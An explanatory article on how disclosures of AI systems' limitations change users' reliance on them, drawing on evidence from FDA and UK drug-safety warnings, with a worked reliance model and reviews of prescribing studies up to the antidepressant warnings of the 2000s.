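# How disclosing an AI system's limitations changes reliance on it, with evidence from drug warnings

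## What counts as disclosing a limitation, and what is calibrated reliance?

A limitation disclosure is a statement to users about an AI system's errors or weaknesses that are known to its makers or testers. Examples include the line beneath a chatbot's text box about possible mistakes and a statement in a nurses' manual that a triage tool performs poorly on infants. Some readers ignore the disclosure. Others become more careful on the tasks the weakness affects and use the system as before for the rest, which is presumably what the writer hoped for. Still others lose trust in the whole system and stop using it even for work it does well.

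Most experiments on how people respond to these statements are recent. Medicine has a longer record. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has put prominent risk warnings on some drug labels since 1979, and researchers have tracked what doctors prescribed before and after the warnings. Comparing the two bodies of evidence requires knowing what kind of statement people received and what a good response would have been.

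### Four kinds of disclosure

In a general warning, such as "ChatGPT can make mistakes", the developer states that errors are possible without saying where. The warning applies equally to every answer, so users cannot use it to tell good answers from bad ones.

An overall accuracy figure is a single number for the whole system, such as "correct on 84% of test questions". It can correct a mistaken belief about how good the system is in general, and Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, suggest it for people whose problem is that mistaken belief. However, the figure does not vary from case to case. Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, point out that someone who knows only the past performance of the AI and of the person can do no better than always defer to whichever has the better record, so the pair can never outperform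 the better of the two.

In a failure description, the developer names the kinds of task or input on which the system tends to fail. Fok and Weld give the example of a camera's automatic exposure, which is usually accurate but can err on snowy landscapes, so experienced photographers override it when they see snow. The developer can also name the kinds of output that are more likely to be wrong. For example, a user who knows that a screening tool almost never raises a false alarm can accept its positive results and scrutinise only the negative ones.

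A per-answer confidence signal is a mark, number or phrase beside an answer that indicates how likely that answer is to be right, such as "62% likely" next to a suggested diagnosis. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) notes that these signals affect how much people over-rely, but that computing them reliably is harder for large language models than it was for older predictive systems. A signal that does not track correctness can mislead people. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people to judge whether used cars were overpriced, with advice from a language model. Half of them could also see whether the model's separate readings of the photographs and the specifications agreed. The researchers had chosen the cars so that the advice was right 75% of the time whether or not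 the readings agreed, yet people who saw agreement followed the advice more.

### Reliance, over-reliance and under-reliance

Reliance is a behaviour, acting on a system's output, whereas trust is an attitude. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 experiments, Raees and Papangelis (2026) observe that a person may distrust a system and still have to rely on it. Ibrahim and colleagues note that people also rely on a system to save time or reduce their workload. Users who report less trust after reading a disclosure may therefore still act on the next answer.

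Measuring reliance takes some care. Counting how often a person's answer matches the AI's overstates it, because the person would often have given the same answer unaided. Guo and colleagues therefore define the level of reliance only over cases of disagreement:

γ = Pr[final answer = AI's answer | AI's answer ≠ person's own answer]

To compute this, an experimenter has to collect the person's own answer before revealing the advice, and 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed did so. When the answers are numbers, researchers often use the weight of advice, which is how far a person moves from their first answer toward the adviser's, as a share of the distance between the two. Someone who first guesses 100, sees an adviser's 200 and settles on 130 has given the advice a weight of 0.3.

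Over-reliance is accepting the system's output when it is wrong. Under-reliance is rejecting the output when it is right and the person's own answer is wrong. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) measures both as rates in cases where the person's first answer differs from the AI's. In those cases, the over-reliance rate is the share of the AI's wrong answers that people switch to, and the under-reliance rate is the share of its right answers that they don't switch to.

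Both errors occurred in the used-car experiment. Participants rejected the advice in 30.5% of trials. The table divides all trials by whether the person accepted the advice and whether the advice was right. The acceptance figures were calculated by subtraction.

| | Advice right (75% of trials) | Advice wrong (25% of trials) |
|---|---|---|
| Person accepts it | 54.2% | 15.3% (over-reliance) |
| Person rejects it | 20.8% (under-reliance) | 9.7% |

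Each car was either reasonably priced or overpriced, so anyone who rejected correct advice gave a wrong answer. Participants saw the advice from the start, so the top row includes cases where they would have agreed anyway. They were right in 63.9% of trials, less than the 75% they would have reached by accepting all the advice.

Suppose a warning makes these people reject the advice in ten more trials out of every hundred. If all ten are trials where they had been over-relying, accuracy rises to 73.9%. If all ten are trials where they had been rightly accepting good advice, it falls to 53.9%. If the warning makes people more reluctant across the board, the ten come from both groups in proportion. About 78% of the accepted advice was right, so accuracy falls to roughly 58%. Measured use of the advice falls by the same ten points in all three cases.

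A rise in use is just as hard to interpret. In the same experiment, accuracy rose from 61.8% with the plainest display to 66.9% with the fullest, while the share of the AI's errors that people caught fell from 43.8% to 35.4%. People had become more willing to agree with the AI, which raised their accuracy because the AI was usually right. In *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022), participants who also saw a predicted outcome followed more of the right recommendations but overrode fewer of the wrong ones, so their accuracy hardly changed.

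### Calibrated reliance

Calibrated reliance means relying on the system where it does better than the available alternative, and not elsewhere. Irlenbusch (2026) writes in *Human Trust in AI*, a survey of economic experiments, that calibration "cannot be inferred from use" alone; assessing it requires comparing behaviour with evidence of how well the system performs.

Many researchers use a simpler standard, under which reliance is appropriate if the person accepts right answers and rejects wrong ones. Fok and Weld call this outcome-graded reliance and object that nobody can apply it until the outcome is known. They also object that it can give opposite verdicts on identical decisions. For example, two loan applications may look the same in every respect and get the same recommendation, but then one borrower repays and the other defaults. Fok and Weld prefer strategy-graded reliance, which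 means accepting the recommendation when one can expect the AI to outperform the person. If a person has historically been right 60% of the time and an AI 99.999% of the time, deferring to the AI was sensible even in the rare case where it turns out to be wrong.

Calibrated reliance describes a user's overall strategy, while over-reliance and under-reliance describe single outcomes. A perfectly calibrated user will therefore still over-rely sometimes, and a disclosure that prevented every case of over-reliance would probably cause other harm, such as under-reliance.

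Guo and colleagues explain a puzzle that comes from mixing the two standards. In several experiments, people with AI advice did worse than the AI alone, which suggests too little reliance, yet the researchers traced most of the loss to people accepting wrong advice, which looks like too much. They distinguish reliance loss, which comes from following the AI too often or too seldom overall, from discrimination loss, which comes from following it in the wrong cases. A person can therefore rely on the AI the right amount overall and still lose a great deal by choosing the wrong cases.

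### A worked example with 100 tasks

In a hypothetical set of 100 tasks, 80 are type A and 20 are type B. The AI is right on 95% of type A tasks and 40% of type B tasks. A person working alone is right on 75% of each type.

| What the person does | Right on A (of 80) | Right on B (of 20) | Total right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always relies on the AI | 76 | 8 | 84 |
| Relies on A only (calibrated) | 76 | 15 | 91 |
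| Never relies | 60 | 15 | 75 |
| Relies on half of A and none of B | 68 | 15 | 83 |

In the bottom row, a user reads a warning about type B, follows it completely, and also stops using the AI on half of type A. The total is 83, one fewer than without the warning.

Disclosure can add at most 7 right answers here, raising the total from 84 to 91. Which tasks the person gives to the AI matters more than how many. Under calibrated reliance, the person gives it 80 tasks. If the person instead picks 80 tasks at random, the expected total is 82.2, and all of the shortfall from 91 is discrimination loss.

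If the user stops relying on the AI for type B tasks, they gain 20 × (0.75 − 0.40) = 7 right answers. If they stop relying on it for all type A tasks, they lose 80 × (0.95 − 0.75) = 16. If s is the share of type A tasks on which the warning makes them stop relying on the AI, the total is 84 + 7 − 16s, which equals the original 84 when s = 7/16, or about 44%. The warning therefore does net harm only if the user needlessly gives up the AI on more than 35 of the 80 type A tasks.

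Spillover is a change in behaviour towards tasks, patients or systems that the warning did not name. In this example, the whole drop in use on type A tasks is spillover. Overcorrection is a fall in use greater than the disclosed limitation justifies. It begins with the first type A task for which the user stops relying on the system, long before the total falls below 84. In the extreme case, reliance collapses and the total is 75. Substitution is a switch from what the warning covers to an alternative, which may be safer or riskier.

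In general, let n be the number of tasks of a type, a the AI's accuracy on that type and h the person's accuracy alone. Let r be the share of reliance on type B that the warning removes, and s the share it removes on type A. Starting from a user who always relies, the change in right answers is:

change = r × n(B) × [h(B) − a(B)] − s × n(A) × [a(A) − h(A)]

The warning does net harm once s exceeds r × n(B) × [h(B) − a(B)] divided by n(A) × [a(A) − h(A)].

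If readers only half obey the warning (r = 0.5), the gain on B shrinks to 3.5 and the break-even point drops to about 22%, so less spillover is enough to cancel the benefit. Rarer weaknesses also lower the break-even point. If only 5 of the 100 tasks were type B, with the same accuracies, losing a little over 9% of reliance on type A would cancel the benefit.

Suppose instead that the warning cuts use by the same fraction on every type of task, so that r = s. The change is then r × (7 − 16), which is negative for any r above zero. Halving use gives 79.5, midway between always relying and never relying. A uniform cut can raise the total only when the person alone outperforms the AI over the whole mix of tasks, and this is the main theoretical worry about general warnings. An overall accuracy figure doesn't show the user which tasks to rely on the AI for either. A user who learns that the AI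 is right on 84% of tasks, and knows their own figure is 75%, should rely on it for every task, including type B. To reach 91, this user would need a failure description or a sound confidence signal, and would have to be able to recognise a type B task when they meet one.

So far the person who leaves the AI works alone. In practice they may turn to a search engine, a colleague or a rival AI system. Let m be the share of abandoned tasks that go to such an alternative, and q its accuracy. The formula gains a substitution term:

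m × { r × n(B) × [q(B) − h(B)] + s × n(A) × [q(A) − h(A)] }

The term is positive if the alternative is better than the person alone and negative if it is worse. The user who drops all of B and half of A might send every abandoned task to the alternative. If the alternative is right 60% of the time, the total falls from 83 to 74, and the break-even point falls from 44% to about 14%. If it is right 85% of the time, the total is 89, and the warning cannot do net harm even if the user abandons the AI altogether.

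The example counts all errors as equally serious, but often they aren't. If a mistake on type B is w times as serious as one on type A, the gain becomes 7w, and once w passes about 2.3 the warning is worth giving even if people stop relying on the AI completely. A regulator facing a fatal side effect may reasonably accept a lot of overcorrection. The example also ignores the time the AI saves, and it assumes that a person who does not rely on an answer gains nothing from seeing it. That assumption fails when answers are easy to check. Fok and Weld imagine an AI that is right only 10% of the time but whose answers people can verify perfectly. Someone who is 50% accurate alone would reach 55% with it. Refusing to rely on AI is also not always a miscalculation. Irlenbusch notes that some people reject AI on grounds of agency or dignity, which a count of right answers leaves out.

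### How drug warnings reach doctors and patients

FDA's strongest drug-label warning is the boxed warning, which many doctors call a black box warning. According to FDA's *Warnings and Precautions, Contraindications, and Boxed Warning Sections of Labeling* (2011), the agency ordinarily uses it when a reaction is so serious relative to the drug's benefit that prescribers must weigh it, when careful use can prevent or lessen a serious reaction, or when the drug is safe only under restrictions. *Boxed Warnings and Other FDA Communication Tools* (Marks and Weiss, 2010) stresses that a boxed warning is not a contraindication, which is an instruction never to use the drug in a given situation. It adds that FDA more commonly imposes boxed warnings after approval, once reports of harm have come in.

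FDA also announces new risks outside the label in dated public advisories, now called Drug Safety Communications. One from 21 April 2010 covers a new boxed warning about severe liver injury with propylthiouracil, a thyroid drug (FDA, *2010 Drug Safety Communications*). Prescribers also receive letters directly, usually from the manufacturer and sometimes from FDA. In *Dear Health Care Provider Letters* (2014), FDA asks that these letters take no more than two pages to state the new risk, the patients it concerns and what the prescriber should do. Patients receive less information. For some drugs, the pharmacist must give them a Medication Guide, a leaflet in FDA-approved wording, but not every boxed warning comes with one (Gianutsos, 2026, *Dissemination of Risk Information*, a course for pharmacists).

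Writing drug warnings poses much the same problem as writing AI disclosures. In its 2011 guidance, FDA tells manufacturers to avoid uninformative phrases such as "use with caution" and instead give specific steps, such as a lower dose or more frequent monitoring. In AI disclosure terms, this means replacing a general warning with something closer to a failure description.

Drug warnings are useful to study because a regulator announces a known risk on a known date, and prescription and insurance records show what doctors did before and after it. Researchers usually analyse these records as an interrupted time series, which compares the level and trend of an outcome before and after a dated event. Gianutsos reports that use of the newer antipsychotics was growing by 34% a year before a 2005 advisory about deaths among elderly patients with dementia, so comparing averages without accounting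 for this trend would have understated the change that followed. The design alone cannot rule out that another event in the same month, such as a rival drug's launch, affected the outcome.

Drug warnings are an imperfect comparison for AI disclosures. A drug stays the same after its warning, while a developer can change a model, and with it the limitation, from one week to the next. Doctors also choose for patients, who bear the result, and can often prescribe another licensed drug instead.

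## How much do drug risk warnings change prescribing?

Doctors usually prescribe less of a drug after a regulator warns about it. Estimates of the average drop range from about 6% for an ordinary safety advisory to about 42% for letters in which UK regulators restricted a drug's use. Doctors have been more willing to follow advice to stop prescribing a drug than advice to keep prescribing it and run extra tests.

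### Four kinds of advice

Much of what researchers know about US drug warnings comes from a systematic review, *Impact of FDA Risk Communications on Health Care Utilization and Health Behaviors* (Dusetzina, 2012). The review screened 1,432 records from 1990 to 2010 and kept 49 studies, which covered 16 drugs or drug classes. A third of the studies concerned antidepressants. Most relied on insurance or pharmacy claims, which show what pharmacies dispensed but not what doctors and patients discussed. The review sorted the warnings by whether FDA had recommended monitoring patients more closely, not prescribing two drugs together, avoiding the drug in one group of patients, or using it with general caution.

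When FDA advised closer monitoring, such as regular blood tests, doctors mostly responded by prescribing less of the drug. Monitoring rose only modestly and briefly, and repeating the advice added little. For example, glucose testing did not change after FDA advised doctors to check patients on antipsychotics for diabetes and high blood fats, according to UChicago Medicine's *Study* (2012), a summary of the review published by its director's university. *Impact of Safety-Related Regulatory Action on Clinical Practice* (Piening, Haaijer-Ruskamp and colleagues, 2012), which reviewed 50 articles from several countries, includes exceptions. Two of its three articles on troglitazone, a diabetes drug that could damage the liver, reported more laboratory testing after the warnings.

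Monitoring advice is probably the closest match to an AI limitation disclosure, since the developer usually wants people to keep using the system but check its work. Monitoring a patient takes effort, and a doctor can avoid it by choosing another drug. That may be why use of the drugs fell while testing barely changed.

Advice not to combine certain drugs reduced co-prescribing, but slowly. Cisapride, a heartburn drug, could cause dangerous heart rhythms when patients took it with certain other medicines. The FDA first warned doctors about these combinations in February 1995, but UChicago Medicine reports that co-prescribing fell sharply only after a third alert in June 1998. In most of the review's examples, co-prescribing took more than a year or several warnings to decline.

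Advice to avoid a drug in one group of patients often cut use sharply in that group. It also cut use modestly among patients who were not at risk, according to *Many Federal drug risk alerts fail to achieve the recommended changes*, a summary from the Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, a government body that helped fund the review. The warnings about antidepressants for children and adolescents are the best-known case.

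General cautions had the most varied results. After FDA announced a heart risk with the diabetes drug rosiglitazone, patients moved to other diabetes drugs with less risk. FDA also warned that people with asthma should not take long-acting beta agonists, a class of inhaled drug, without a second medicine that controls the disease. But few patients had been taking the two together, and the number did not rise significantly after the warning. Here too, FDA was asking doctors to add a safeguard rather than prescribe less.

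### The three numbers in an interrupted time series

To measure how much a warning changed prescribing, researchers need to estimate what would have happened without it. In an interrupted time series, they base that estimate on the drug's prescribing trend before the warning.

Guthrie, Clark and colleagues (2013), in *Differential Impact of Two Risk Communications on Antipsychotic Prescribing*, used the method to study two UK warnings about antipsychotics for people with dementia, who often receive these drugs for behavioural symptoms such as agitation. Their data came from 87 Scottish general practices between 2001 and 2011. For each quarter, they calculated the percentage of dementia patients aged 65 or over who received at least one antipsychotic prescription. With a single warning, the model is:

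prescribing in quarter t = a + b × t + c × (1 after the warning, 0 before) + d × (quarters since the warning)

Here, a is the starting level and b is the prior trend. Before the first warning, in March 2004, the percentage was rising by 0.61 points a quarter. Extending that trend gives a forecast of prescribing without the warning.

The change in level, c, is the immediate gap between forecast and actual prescribing. In 2004 it was −5.94 points (95% confidence interval −6.64 to −5.23).

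The change in trend, d, is the slope after the warning minus the slope before it. It was −0.54 points a quarter, so the new slope was 0.61 − 0.54 = 0.07, almost flat.

The estimated effect after k quarters is c + d × k, so it depends on when one measures it. After four quarters, prescribing was 5.94 + 4 × 0.54 = 8.1 points below the forecast. By early 2009, the gap was about 16 points. Actual prescribing was then 18.4%, so the forecast implies that more than a third of dementia patients would have been on an antipsychotic without a warning. Growth would probably have slowed before then anyway. The estimate of the immediate drop is more trustworthy because it does not depend on a long forecast.

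### Two warnings about antipsychotics in dementia

The 2004 warning concerned the drugs risperidone and olanzapine. Regulators sent it to all prescribers in a letter marked "Urgent message". They wrote that the risk of stroke outweighed the likely benefit for behavioural symptoms of dementia, and that doctors should not use either drug for those symptoms. They also told doctors to review the treatment of dementia patients already taking a drug of this type.

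The second warning, in March 2009, extended the concern to all antipsychotics. It appeared in a bulletin with limited circulation. Regulators asked doctors to weigh risks and benefits carefully, but did not explicitly tell them to review or stop existing treatment.

| Warning | Trend before (points per quarter) | Immediate change (points) | Trend after (points per quarter) |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2004 letter | +0.61 | −5.94 | +0.07 |
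| March 2009 bulletin | +0.07 | +0.06 (not significant) | −0.44 |

Changes in starting and stopping antipsychotics fit the advice. Right after the 2004 letter, more patients stopped taking them and fewer started. After the 2009 bulletin, the number starting fell gradually and the number stopping did not change.

Some dementia patients switched to a different drug in 2004. In a single quarter, the share on risperidone fell from 12.5% to 5.6%, and the share on olanzapine fell from 3.3% to 1.5%. These falls total 8.7 points, but the share on any antipsychotic fell by only about 6, so other antipsychotics probably replaced around a third of the lost prescribing. At first the main replacement was haloperidol. Patients who switched may have gained little safety, because regulators wrote in the 2004 letter that they could not exclude a stroke risk with other antipsychotics, and by 2009 they were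 warning about all of them. Prescribing of sleeping pills, anti-anxiety drugs and antidepressants also rose by 1.3 to 1.8 points after the letter, but Guthrie and colleagues found that these rises were brief.

Two warnings are not enough evidence to conclude that direct letters with firm instructions work and vague bulletins don't, because the warnings differed in delivery, wording and the drugs they covered. The circumstances also differed. Prescribing was rising in 2004 and flat in 2009, and the doctors who were easiest to persuade may already have changed their habits after the first warning.

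The bulletin may not have caused the slow decline after 2009. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) had reported on the same risk in December 2008, and the English government published a dementia strategy in February 2009 and a critical report on antipsychotics that November. Guthrie and colleagues accept that the link with the bulletin could be spurious. Prescribing of sleeping pills, anti-anxiety drugs and antidepressants also began to fall in 2009, although the bulletin was about antipsychotics, which suggests a broader cause.

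England offers a rough comparison because the government there backed the 2009 warning with a commitment to cut antipsychotic use in dementia by two-thirds. The share of dementia patients on these drugs fell from 17.0% in 2006 to 6.8% in 2011 in England, and from 16.9% to 13.5% in Scotland. But part of the English fall may come from record-keeping, because the number of people with a recorded diagnosis of dementia more than doubled in England over the period, while it rose by about a third in Scotland.

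### A letter with little visible effect

In September 2015, European regulators wrote to doctors that patients with severe uncontrolled high blood pressure must not take mirabegron, a treatment for overactive bladder. Moriarty, Razzaque and colleagues (2018), in *Prescribing Variation in General Practices in England*, examined the letter's effect in 7,408 practices, nearly all those in England. Mirabegron's share of prescriptions for overactive bladder had been growing by 0.294 percentage points a month. It did not drop significantly after the letter, but its monthly growth slowed by 0.036 points, or about an eighth. Prescribing immediately fell in 1.8% of practices and rose in 1.9%.

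Doctors had few good alternatives to mirabegron, and regulators recommended none in the letter. The other drugs for overactive bladder can cause constipation, dizziness and cognitive impairment, which older people are especially prone to. National guidelines also made mirabegron a second choice, so many patients taking it had probably already tried something else. Practices with more patients, and those in poorer areas, were less likely to cut back. Moriarty and colleagues think this may be because their doctors had less time to review prescriptions.

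These numbers are consistent with doctors following the letter. The letter ruled out the drug only for people with very high blood pressure, and practice-level data cannot show whether those people stopped taking it. The ideal response, equivalent to calibrated reliance on an AI system, would have been for all of them to stop and everyone else to continue. Total prescribing would then have hardly changed.

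The opposite can also happen. *Mixed Impact of Direct Healthcare Professional Communications When Considering Proximal Outcomes* (de Vries, Denig and colleagues, 2025) cites a letter that restricted the use of a hormonal drug, cyproterone with ethinylestradiol. Doctors prescribed less of it overall, but the proportion of prescribing in the patients the letter was about did not improve. Judged only by total use, that letter would look like a success and the mirabegron letter would look like a failure.

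### Weak study designs exaggerate success

Many studies of warnings compare drug use before and after the warning without accounting for the earlier trend. Piening and colleagues sorted the analyses in their review by method, and classed an analysis as a before-and-after study if it had at most a few measurements on each side of the warning.

| Result reported | Before-and-after analyses (25) | Interrupted time series analyses (27) |
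|---|---|---|
| Intended effect | 18 (72%) | 11 (41%) |
| Mixed effect | 2 (8%) | 11 (41%) |
| No effect (by subtraction) | 5 (20%) | 5 (19%) |

Before-and-after studies and time series analyses found no effect about equally often, but many of the time series analyses reported mixed results, such as a fall in total use without a change in laboratory testing or illness. The choice of drugs may also explain some of the gap between the methods. All six articles on the intended effects of warnings about newer contraceptive pills used before-and-after designs, and those warnings had set off a public scare with very large effects. Neither method can separate the effect of a warning from the effects of simultaneous events, and Piening and colleagues found no study that could rule out the influence of factors such as media coverage.

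In US veterans' hospitals, the share of patients with chemotherapy-related anaemia who received epoetin fell from 22% in 2005 to 1% by 2012. FDA added a boxed warning about blood clots and early death in 2007. *End of an era of administering erythropoiesis stimulating agents* (Hoque, Chen and colleagues, 2020) found that use was already declining, and that the extra drop at the time of the warning was 4.3 percentage points. A simple before-and-after comparison might have wrongly attributed most of the fall to the warning. The paper also found no evidence that the warning reduced clots or deaths.

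### What later reviews found

Reviews published since 2020 broadly support the 2012 finding that warnings change prescribing on average, but not reliably. Their estimates of the average effect differ.

Weatherburn, Guthrie and colleagues (2020), in *Impact of medicines regulatory risk communications in the UK on prescribing*, gathered 40 studies of 25 UK warnings. Because the studies' methods varied so much, they re-analysed the published data in one way wherever possible. They compared prescribing 12 months after each warning with the level forecast from the prior trend. Prescribing was on average 34% below forecast when regulators restricted a drug's use or changed its approved uses, and 11% below when they told doctors to be aware of a new risk without recommending action. The 34% figure is imprecise, with a confidence interval from 12% to 55%.

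Weatherburn and colleagues also compared delivery methods. Prescribing fell by 47% after direct letters and 13% after bulletins. This comparison overstates the effect of letters, because regulators are more likely to use them to announce that a drug is leaving the market. Among warnings that only restricted a drug's use, prescribing fell by 42% after letters and 17% after bulletins. This result is consistent with the difference between the two Scottish warnings, but it doesn't independently confirm it, because the pooled data include the Scottish study.

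Half of the 40 studies looked at patients' health, but only ten of those had data that the researchers could re-analyse. The results for health were more mixed than those for prescribing. The outcomes that regulators hoped to reduce fell by 10% on average, but unintended harms rose by 7%. Weatherburn and colleagues rated most of the evidence at high risk of bias because news of a danger often reaches doctors before the official warning does.

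Published studies tend to concern famous warnings, so Morrow, Mintzes and colleagues (2022), in *Influence of drug safety advisories on drug utilisation*, used fixed rules to select advisories issued in Canada, Denmark, the UK and the US between 2009 and 2015. They then analysed prescription records themselves. As a control for each advisory, they subtracted the change in use of the same drug in a country that had not issued a similar warning at the time. If no such country was suitable, they subtracted the change in an earlier period instead.

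Across 20 advisories that did not concern dosage, prescriptions fell by an average of 5.8%, with a confidence interval from 0.7% to 10.9%. The fall exceeded 5% after eight of the advisories and 10% after five. Before adjustment for the controls, the changes ranged from a 29% fall for the diabetes drug pioglitazone, after a warning about bladder cancer, to a 5.5% rise for methylphenidate, which treats attention deficit disorder.

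Four more advisories did concern dosage. In one, FDA warned that the sleeping pill zolpidem could leave people impaired and advised lower doses. Doctors shifted towards weaker pills, but the average quantity that pharmacies dispensed went up. The total amount of the drug rose by about 18% relative to the control, which seems to have defeated the purpose of the advice.

Morrow and colleagues argue that their average is the more realistic one, and it is probably the better guide to the effect of a single, ordinary advisory. But they excluded advisories about whole drug classes and those with another important intervention within six months, and only one advisory in their sample made a major change to a drug's approved uses. The exclusions make the estimate cleaner but remove many of the warnings most likely to have a large effect. The average from Weatherburn and colleagues is closer to what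 happens when regulators act strongly on a widely used drug and researchers think the result worth studying.

Two other reviews counted the studies in which warnings worked instead of averaging effects. In one of them, *Do drug‐related safety warnings have the expected impact on drug therapy?*, Georgi, Lämmel and colleagues (2020) judged warnings effective in 28 of 72 studies (39%), partly effective in 26 (36%) and ineffective in 12 (17%). The success rate was 23% for psychiatric drugs and 53% for others, so the older literature's heavy focus on antidepressants may have made warnings look less effective than they are for other drugs.

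Measuring the wrong outcome or the wrong patients can give a misleading result for an individual warning, as with the mirabegron letter, but it does not seem to explain the mixed record overall. De Vries and colleagues collected 60 publications on 31 European letters and matched each message to the result it should affect most directly, such as the amount of testing for a letter about testing. Warnings did not look significantly more effective when researchers had measured that result or had studied the patients at risk. Only 30 of 103 outcomes showed a high impact, meaning that at least three-quarters of the analyses found a significant effect in the intended direction.

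*Impact of EMA regulatory label changes on systemic diclofenac initiation* examined restrictions on a common painkiller in Scotland, England, Denmark and the Netherlands. It found that their impact varied between countries and noted that there is no threshold for calling such regulatory action a success.

### Features of the more effective warnings

Dusetzina reports that prescribing was more likely to change when warnings were specific, when regulators repeated them, and when doctors had an alternative treatment. The evidence for each is suggestive at best, because regulators do not assign features to warnings at random.

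The main evidence for giving specific instructions is the gap between 34% and 11% in the UK data. Morrow and colleagues found a difference in the same direction, with prescriptions falling by 11% after advisories with prescribing advice that applied immediately to more than a small group of patients, and by 4% after the rest. With only five advisories in the first group, the difference was not statistically significant. Stronger evidence of harm could also explain the larger falls. Regulators presumably give firm orders when that evidence is strong, and doctors might have responded to it however the warning was worded.

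Repetition seems to have helped with cisapride. Piening and colleagues note that the US letters of 1995 and 1996 had no impact, while those from 1998 onwards did have an impact. But by then doctors had also had three more years to hear about the danger from other sources. Repeating advice that doctors find burdensome probably does not make them follow it, since repeated advice to monitor patients achieved little.

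The contrast between rosiglitazone and mirabegron suggests that a drug is easier to give up when an alternative is available, though the alternative may not be safer.

How a warning is delivered seems to matter mainly because it affects whether the doctor sees it at all. Direct letters did better than bulletins in the UK, but Piening and colleagues found similar success rates for letters, boxed warnings and public advisories (56%, 57% and 61%). Regulators do not always use the most direct channel for the most serious risks. They sent UK health professionals seven direct letters about other drugs in the same quarter that the antipsychotic warning appeared in a little-read bulletin. Guthrie and colleagues say none of those letters involved harm on the scale of antipsychotics in dementia, which by one estimate were killing about 1,800 people a year in the UK.

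De Vries and colleagues looked at the most direct outcomes in the patients at risk and found no relationship between how deadly a risk was and how strongly doctors reacted to it.

Warnings also affect new prescriptions more than existing ones. A doctor choosing a drug has to make a decision anyway, while changing an existing prescription means reopening a decision that seemed settled. The 2004 letter may have had its large immediate effect because regulators explicitly told doctors to reconsider existing prescriptions. *How direct healthcare professional communications are operationalised by general practitioners*, a survey of doctors and pharmacists in Ireland, suggests building alerts into patients' electronic records so that doctors see the advice when they prescribe.

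Experiments could settle some of these questions. Weatherburn and colleagues point out that regulators could randomly assign doctors to receive either the standard warning or an improved one, since it would be unfair to give some doctors no warning. In 2018, Moriarty and colleagues knew of only one randomised trial of an addition to the usual warning, an extra email sent to some health professionals.

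Doctors may also respond to a warning without knowing its details. The 2012 review found that physicians and patients were largely unaware of the specific recommendations in the warnings they had received. A doctor who remembers only that a drug is dangerous cannot limit the response to the patients at risk.

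## Why do drug warnings affect patients they do not name?

After the FDA warned in 2003 that antidepressants might make some children suicidal, doctors also prescribed fewer of them to adults. In contrast, after the White House urged pregnant women in September 2025 to limit their use of acetaminophen, the painkiller in Tylenol, emergency doctors ordered less of it for pregnant patients but not for other women. The effects probably differed because readers could see why the acetaminophen risk would be limited to pregnancy, but not why the antidepressant risk would end at 18. Nobody has tested this explanation directly, and researchers have measured little of what doctors and patients were thinking.

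### What FDA warned about

In October 2003, the FDA issued a public health advisory about suicidal thoughts or behaviour in children and adolescents taking antidepressants. A year later it required a boxed warning about this risk on every antidepressant, and in early 2005 it supplied the warning's wording and a Medication Guide for patients. In May 2007 it extended the warning to young adults up to age 24, as The Hospitalist reports.

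The earlier messages did mention adults. In March 2004, FDA asked the makers of ten antidepressants to add a warning that doctors should monitor all patients, including adults, for suicidality (Libby, Brent and colleagues, 2007, *Decline in Treatment of Pediatric Depression After FDA Advisory*). The 2005 Medication Guide also said that adults might be at risk, although FDA had not yet reviewed the adult data.

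The evidence for the warnings came from placebo-controlled trials. *Duty to Warn* (Spielmans, Spence-Sing and Parry, 2020) describes how experts from Columbia University classified adverse events from 23 trials in young people without knowing who had received the drug. The odds of suicidality were 1.71 times as high on an antidepressant as on placebo (95% confidence interval 1.14 to 2.77). In a publicly funded trial of 439 depressed adolescents, 9.2% of those taking fluoxetine (Prozac) had a suicidal event in the first 12 weeks, compared with 2.7% of those on placebo.

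Nobody in the 23 trials died by suicide, but this is limited reassurance because most trials excluded people who were already suicidal, and the participants saw clinicians far more regularly than ordinary patients do. *Changes in antidepressant use by young people and suicidal behavior* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2014) reports that most of the recorded events were suicidal thoughts rather than attempts, and that the trials were not designed to measure this risk.

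The FDA wanted doctors to watch patients more closely, not to stop treating them. Depression itself raises the risk of suicide, so a doctor who left a patient untreated because of the warning might only have replaced the drug's risk with the risk from the illness.

### Less treatment and no more monitoring

In *Intended And Unintended Outcomes After FDA Pediatric Antidepressant Warnings*, Soumerai, Koppel and colleagues (2024) found 34 studies of what followed the warnings and kept the 11 whose designs met their criteria for reducing bias. Several of the 11 found significant falls in care for depression, measured by doctors' visits, diagnoses, psychotherapy and antidepressant use. Only one measured whether doctors monitored patients for suicidality more closely, and it found no increase. The reviewers urged caution about that result because so little research exists, HMP Global Learning Network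 reports.

*Frequency of Provider Contact After FDA Advisory on Risk of Pediatric Suicidality* (Morrato and Libby, 2008) measured monitoring using insurance claims for 27,370 children and 193,151 adults who had started antidepressants for a new episode of depression. It found that fewer than 5% of patients saw a clinician as often as recommended before the 2003 advisory, and that the rate did not change afterwards. Doctors may still have asked more about suicidal thoughts without seeing patients more often.

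Treatment fell sharply among the children named in the FDA's advisory. Libby and colleagues studied 65,349 patients aged 5 to 18 with a new diagnosis of depression. If the trend before the advisory had continued, 67% of those diagnosed in September 2005 would have filled a prescription within 30 days for an SSRI, the most commonly prescribed class of antidepressant, but only 28% did. Doctors also diagnosed less depression. In 2005 they recorded 3.5 new episodes per 1,000 girls, compared with a forecast of 6.0, and 2.3 per 1,000 boys, compared with 3.8.

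The same research group found a similar pattern in adults. *Spillover Effects on Treatment of Adult Depression in Primary Care* (Valuck, Libby and colleagues, 2007) analysed 475,838 episodes of depression in people aged 19 to 89. In September 2005, 22% of newly diagnosed adults filled an SSRI prescription within 30 days, compared with a forecast of 53%. Diagnoses in 2005 were more than a quarter below forecast for both men and women.

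Some of those adults were under 25, an age group FDA named later. In a follow-up that ran to mid-2007, the researchers counted only people aged 25 to 89 as adults, as NEJM Clinician notes, leaving out everyone covered by the boxed warning and its extension. Primary care doctors were still diagnosing 29% fewer new cases in these older adults than expected from the earlier trend.

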